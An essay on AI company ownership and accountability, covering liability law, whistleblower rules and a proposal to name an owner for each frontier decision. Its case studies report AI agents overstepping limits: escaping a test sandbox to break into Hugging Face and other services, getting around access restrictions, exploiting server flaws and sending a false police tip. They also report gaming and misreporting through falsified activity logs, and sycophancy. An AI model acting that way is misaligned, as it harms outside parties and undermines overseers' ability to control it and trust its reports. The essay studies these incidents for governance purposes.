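| Meta | Code Llama, an early coding model | Characters capable of romantic role-play | Llama models, with a more cautious policy since 2025 |
| xAI | Bought Cursor | Animated companions since 2025 | Some older Grok models |

Ownership makes the least difference in coding. Business customers and Claude Code drove most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in early 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). With that much money available, almost any owner would want a coding product. Even Musk, who doesn't have to please other shareholders, bought Cursor to catch up.

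Companies differ more over companion chatbots. Meta and xAI, both controlled by their owner-managers, went furthest. Strauss and colleagues describe how Meta relaxed its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play even after parents had sued Character.ai over alleged harm to teenagers. An independent board might have stopped that. But Meta also earns its money from consumers' attention, whereas Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have little use for a romantic chatbot. PitchBook (2026) contrasts Anthropic's contracts with the habits that keep customers at consumer AI businesses. A company that depends on habit has a stronger reason to make its chatbot feel like a friend.

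OpenAI's history suggests that the business model matters more than formal ownership. It parted ways with Replika, an app for creating AI friends, after staff raised concerns about vulnerable users, and in 2021 it prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. The same non-profit had formal control both times, but by 2025 OpenAI had 800 million weekly users of its own, much larger investors and several strong competitors.

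Open release seems to depend more on a company's competitive position than on who owns it. MiniMax and Z.ai sell shares to the public and still publish most of their models, so having outside shareholders doesn't rule it out. A company that is behind can win users and goodwill by giving its model away, while a leader that did so would help its competitors catch up. Meta's policy became more cautious while Mark Zuckerberg remained its controlling shareholder. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly, citing safety. Competition may also have contributed, since Meta was then spending heavily to reach the frontier.

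The leading companies have become alike in less visible ways. According to the United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold basic facts about some of their largest models, such as the number of weights and the size of the training data. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery is also a problem across the industry. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of the conversations in which people asked it for guidance about spirituality, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic has an unusual ownership structure and few reasons to maximise how much people chat, so its models' sycophancy probably comes partly from how companies train models in general.

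Ownership seems to matter most for choices a company can make either way without falling behind. Musk could have Grok's political answers changed, and Anthropic's leaders could refuse two military uses, because neither choice determined whether the company could train its next model. Ownership seems to matter less for buying computing power, which a company needs to keep up. Anthropic's founders pursued growth even though they were well protected from shareholders who might have demanded it. At the end of 2025 the company had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's central estimate, more than Meta's AI laboratory or xAI had, and it has since made very large long-term commitments for more.

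## Who answers when a frontier AI system causes harm?

When a company's choices about what to build hurt somebody, the people who made those choices may not be the ones who pay or take the blame. In March 2018, for example, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

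To *cause* harm is to contribute to it by acting or failing to act, as Uber's engineers, its managers and Vasquez all did. To *decide* is to choose or authorise a step that led to the harm, as Uber did with the brakes. *Blame* is other people's judgement that someone behaved badly, and much of it fell on Vasquez. A person or company is legally *liable* if a court or regulator can punish them or make them pay. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

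### Why responsibility gets lost

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individuals remain responsible if they contributed to the outcome and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance, even if somebody else would have done the same thing. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known or prevented. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an official who objected like one who lied.

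An AI system involves even more parties. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists developers, engineers, data suppliers, project managers, operators, regulators and investors. *No One to Blame* (2026) concludes that sharing responsibility among roles and teams can dilute it until nobody is answerable. This conclusion is more convincing for individuals than for companies, because a court can hold a company liable without identifying which employee made the mistake.

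Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues that blame tends to fall on the human operator nearest to the accident, even if that person had little control over the system. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Vasquez fits this description, although she also failed by watching a phone. At an AI company, the nearest person might be an engineer on call at night, or a customer who clicked "approve" on an agent's fiftieth request of the day.

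Responsibility can also move between organisations. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study and found that many did not see preventing harm as within their power or part of their job. They built one component and expected the people before or after them in the supply chain to deal with the consequences. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the result as engineers taking responsibility only for the parts they directly control. An older interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), similarly found that developers wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to their users.

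The law sometimes holds an intermediary responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that after AI-generated phone calls imitated President Joe Biden's voice, US regulators fined Lingo Telecom, the carrier that transmitted them, $1 million. Lingo could have checked who was calling, although it had not made the voice or written the message.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By these standards, a shareholder without voting rights usually bears little responsibility for a model's behaviour, while an executive who cancels a safety test to save a week bears a lot. The hard cases involve people who had either knowledge or control, but not both.

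### Whom does the law address?

Four laws written for the most advanced models place their duties on the companies that develop those models. Only two of the laws were in force in early December 2026.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
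| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay |

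California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

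Fines under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act go to governments. None of these laws gives injured people a right to compensation, so victims have to rely on ordinary law. In a negligence case, for example, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused them foreseeable damage. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, helps victims a little by stopping defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

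A new EU directive will make some claims easier by treating software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses.

An employer is generally liable for harm its staff negligently cause at work. A victim can also sue an engineer personally, but the company has more money, and California usually requires employers to cover losses employees incur doing their jobs. Most technical staff therefore face little personal liability unless they do something deliberately unlawful. This is fair to an engineer following a bad policy, but it gives the executive who wrote the policy much the same protection.

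### Can liability reach directors and investors?

Injured members of the public cannot sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balanced profit against its purpose. Directors face a more practical threat from their duty of oversight, which also applies in ordinary companies. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, and must not ignore serious warnings it produces.

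Delaware's Supreme Court applied this duty in 2019 to the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court let a shareholder's case against them proceed because the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, insurers paid $237.5 million to settle a similar case against that company's directors. The money went to Boeing, not the victims' families, because shareholders bring such cases on the company's behalf.

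A frontier AI company's board would be in a weak position after the incidents of summer 2026 if it had never asked whether test agents could reach the internet. Winning a case against the directors is still hard, because even a monitoring system that works badly usually satisfies their duty of oversight if they set it up in good faith.

Investors have more protection than directors. Suppose a company worth $50 billion causes $100 billion of damage. Its shareholders can lose the $50 billion, but the victims ordinarily can't make them pay the rest. There are a few exceptions:

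- A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable if they treated the company's money as their own or used the company to commit a fraud. This is rare, and practically unheard of for ordinary shareholders in a listed company.
- An owner is liable for its own conduct. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company could be liable for pollution if it had itself run the polluting factory. By the same reasoning, Alphabet could be liable if its own managers took over a Google DeepMind safety test and ran it carelessly.
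- An investor may have accepted liability by contract, or may have supplied a faulty service that contributed to the harm.

Because of these exceptions, a funder who intervenes in technical work faces more legal risk than one who only provides money. The rule protects passive investors who couldn't have prevented the harm, but it also gives funders a reason not to look closely at how a company manages its risks.

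### What protects employees who report risks?

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and give those who use it monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

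The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works only on pretraining might not be covered. Jacob Coxon, for example, might not have been protected if he had reported a danger before resigning from Anthropic. Other California law protects many more employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

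SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the parties staff may report to. Even if Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, the statute might not have protected those conversations. This gap will matter more as companies give more evaluators access. Legislators could close it by adding approved evaluators to the list.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They are broader in some respects, because they protect contractors as well as employees and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press.

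### The OpenAI agents that reached other companies' systems

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were trying to pass a very hard test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere and got into the systems of Hugging Face and other outside services.

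People had several chances to stop this. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, except for the 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
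| 5–8 July | Security staff responded to an outage, rebuilt the affected software and let testing resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigated another alert, began stopping the tests, traced the intrusion to its own agents and said so publicly |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its statement in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

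Earlier decisions look worse than those of the staff on call on 27 June, who are the obvious people to blame because they saw the suspicious activity and let the test continue. Those staff may not have received the warning from May, which had not reached the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and without the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' reasoning. It later estimated that its current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting around their restrictions, so researchers who never worked on the test may have contributed.

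OpenAI's summary quotes the agents' reasoning at length but does not name anyone who chose the test's settings or approved its restart. A company has good reasons to shield junior staff from public anger, but those reasons are weaker for the senior people who decided which safeguards to apply. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary who those people were.

It is also unclear which of the new laws the incident triggered. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents falsified their activity logs, so the incident may qualify, but lawyers could dispute every part of that definition. The AI Act mainly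 covers models that companies supply in the European Union, and the model that contributed most to the incident was for internal research only.

State officials had begun to investigate by late August. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that others asked it to preserve documents.

### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a form for tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

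The tip never reached an investigator because the website had recorded it as spam. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and judged the effects minimal. It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

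The chain of responsibility is shorter than at OpenAI. Anthropic designed the test, ran it, failed to notice the result for ten weeks and then reported itself. Whoever allowed an agent to act on live websites had control and could have prevented the harm by using copies of the pages. That person may not have thought of police forms in particular, but could have foreseen that random websites would contain forms that real people read.

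Responsibility was more divided in a separate group of incidents, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built all four tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner. Widder and Nafus's interviews would lead one to expect this kind of gap, since each organisation controlled part of the test and apparently neither checked the whole. The earliest incident dated from January. On 23 July, Anthropic began its review, found signs of the problem and stopped all its hacking tests.

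Outsiders know most of the details of both cases because the companies chose to publish them. The companies deserve some credit for this, but it also means that the main account of what went wrong in each case comes from the party with the most to lose.

### A named person for every important decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision about a frontier system to have an identifiable owner. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed, and the outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, while an outside supervisor would see the full record, including the names of those who objected. Every AI agent would also need a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

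The rule about agents fits the Philadelphia case well, because an owner who had to justify each permission would have had to ask why a test of example tasks needed to submit anything to a real website. If OpenAI had recorded who approved a hacking test without the usual monitoring, that person might have reconsidered, and the record would have directed attention to the decision that mattered most. But the record would not have helped anyone understand the warning in May. OpenAI needed a better way to pass information between teams to do that.

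The supervisor Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would be an independent team inside each company, paid from a pooled fund and outside the chief executive's control. It could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a contained environment. The evaluators now inside OpenAI have no such power. The proposal would start with published records, later put the supervisor's power into a contract, and eventually seek legislation, because a company could withdraw from a contract when it mattered most.

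A shutdown imposed from outside a company can also go wrong, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, PBS reports. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw two models and did not provide details of the threat. When Anthropic did not comply, the government issued the export-control order that took both models offline. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the research, said publicly that it did not show a way around the safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

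The episode is a good argument for setting rules before anyone needs to use the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a supervisor would need a standard of evidence, a time limit on each stop, a quick appeal and a published reason for any override. Anthropic had few of these safeguards in June. An executive order that month had asked companies to voluntarily let the government review new models, but gave it no formal role in approving them.

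Their paper offers no trial showing that the measures reduce accidents, and it relies on comparisons with banks, aircraft and factories, which it admits are imperfect. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Scapegoats, delays and committees

Naming people could make scapegoating worse. If OpenAI had publicly named the person responsible for the decision of 27 June, it would probably have named an on-call employee who lacked important information. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the named person to be senior, and by judging the decision on whether it was reasonable at the time instead of on how it turned out. Companies should also record who set the conditions junior staff had to act under, such as who decided which alerts they received.

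Even a fair system may make people too cautious in the wrong places. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a manager responsible for a dangerous-capability test might decide it is safest not to run it, leaving the company ignorant of what its model can do. The record therefore also needs to include decisions not to test.

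The cost of delay depends on what the company stops. Pausing an internal test mostly wastes some computing time, so a low threshold for pausing makes sense. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Withdrawing products that customers rely on is far more expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so an order that took all its models offline for a week could have cost it more than $1 billion. A supervisor should need stronger evidence to order a withdrawal than to interrupt a test.

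Some decisions don't belong to any one person. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of three will release a model only if its safeguards are strong enough and its tests are reliable.

| Member | Are the safeguards strong enough? | Are the tests reliable? | Should the company release it? |
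|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass and the company releases the model, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Naming any one member as the decision-maker would be misleading. The record could instead show each member's answers, much as appeal court judges sign their opinions and dissents, and name whoever chose the voting procedure.

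Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are rarely this collective, so naming the chief executive as the person responsible for them would mostly confirm what the companies already state in their own rules. Publishing names would reveal more about earlier choices, such as which monitoring to leave off during a test, because the companies seldom specify in their published rules who makes those choices.
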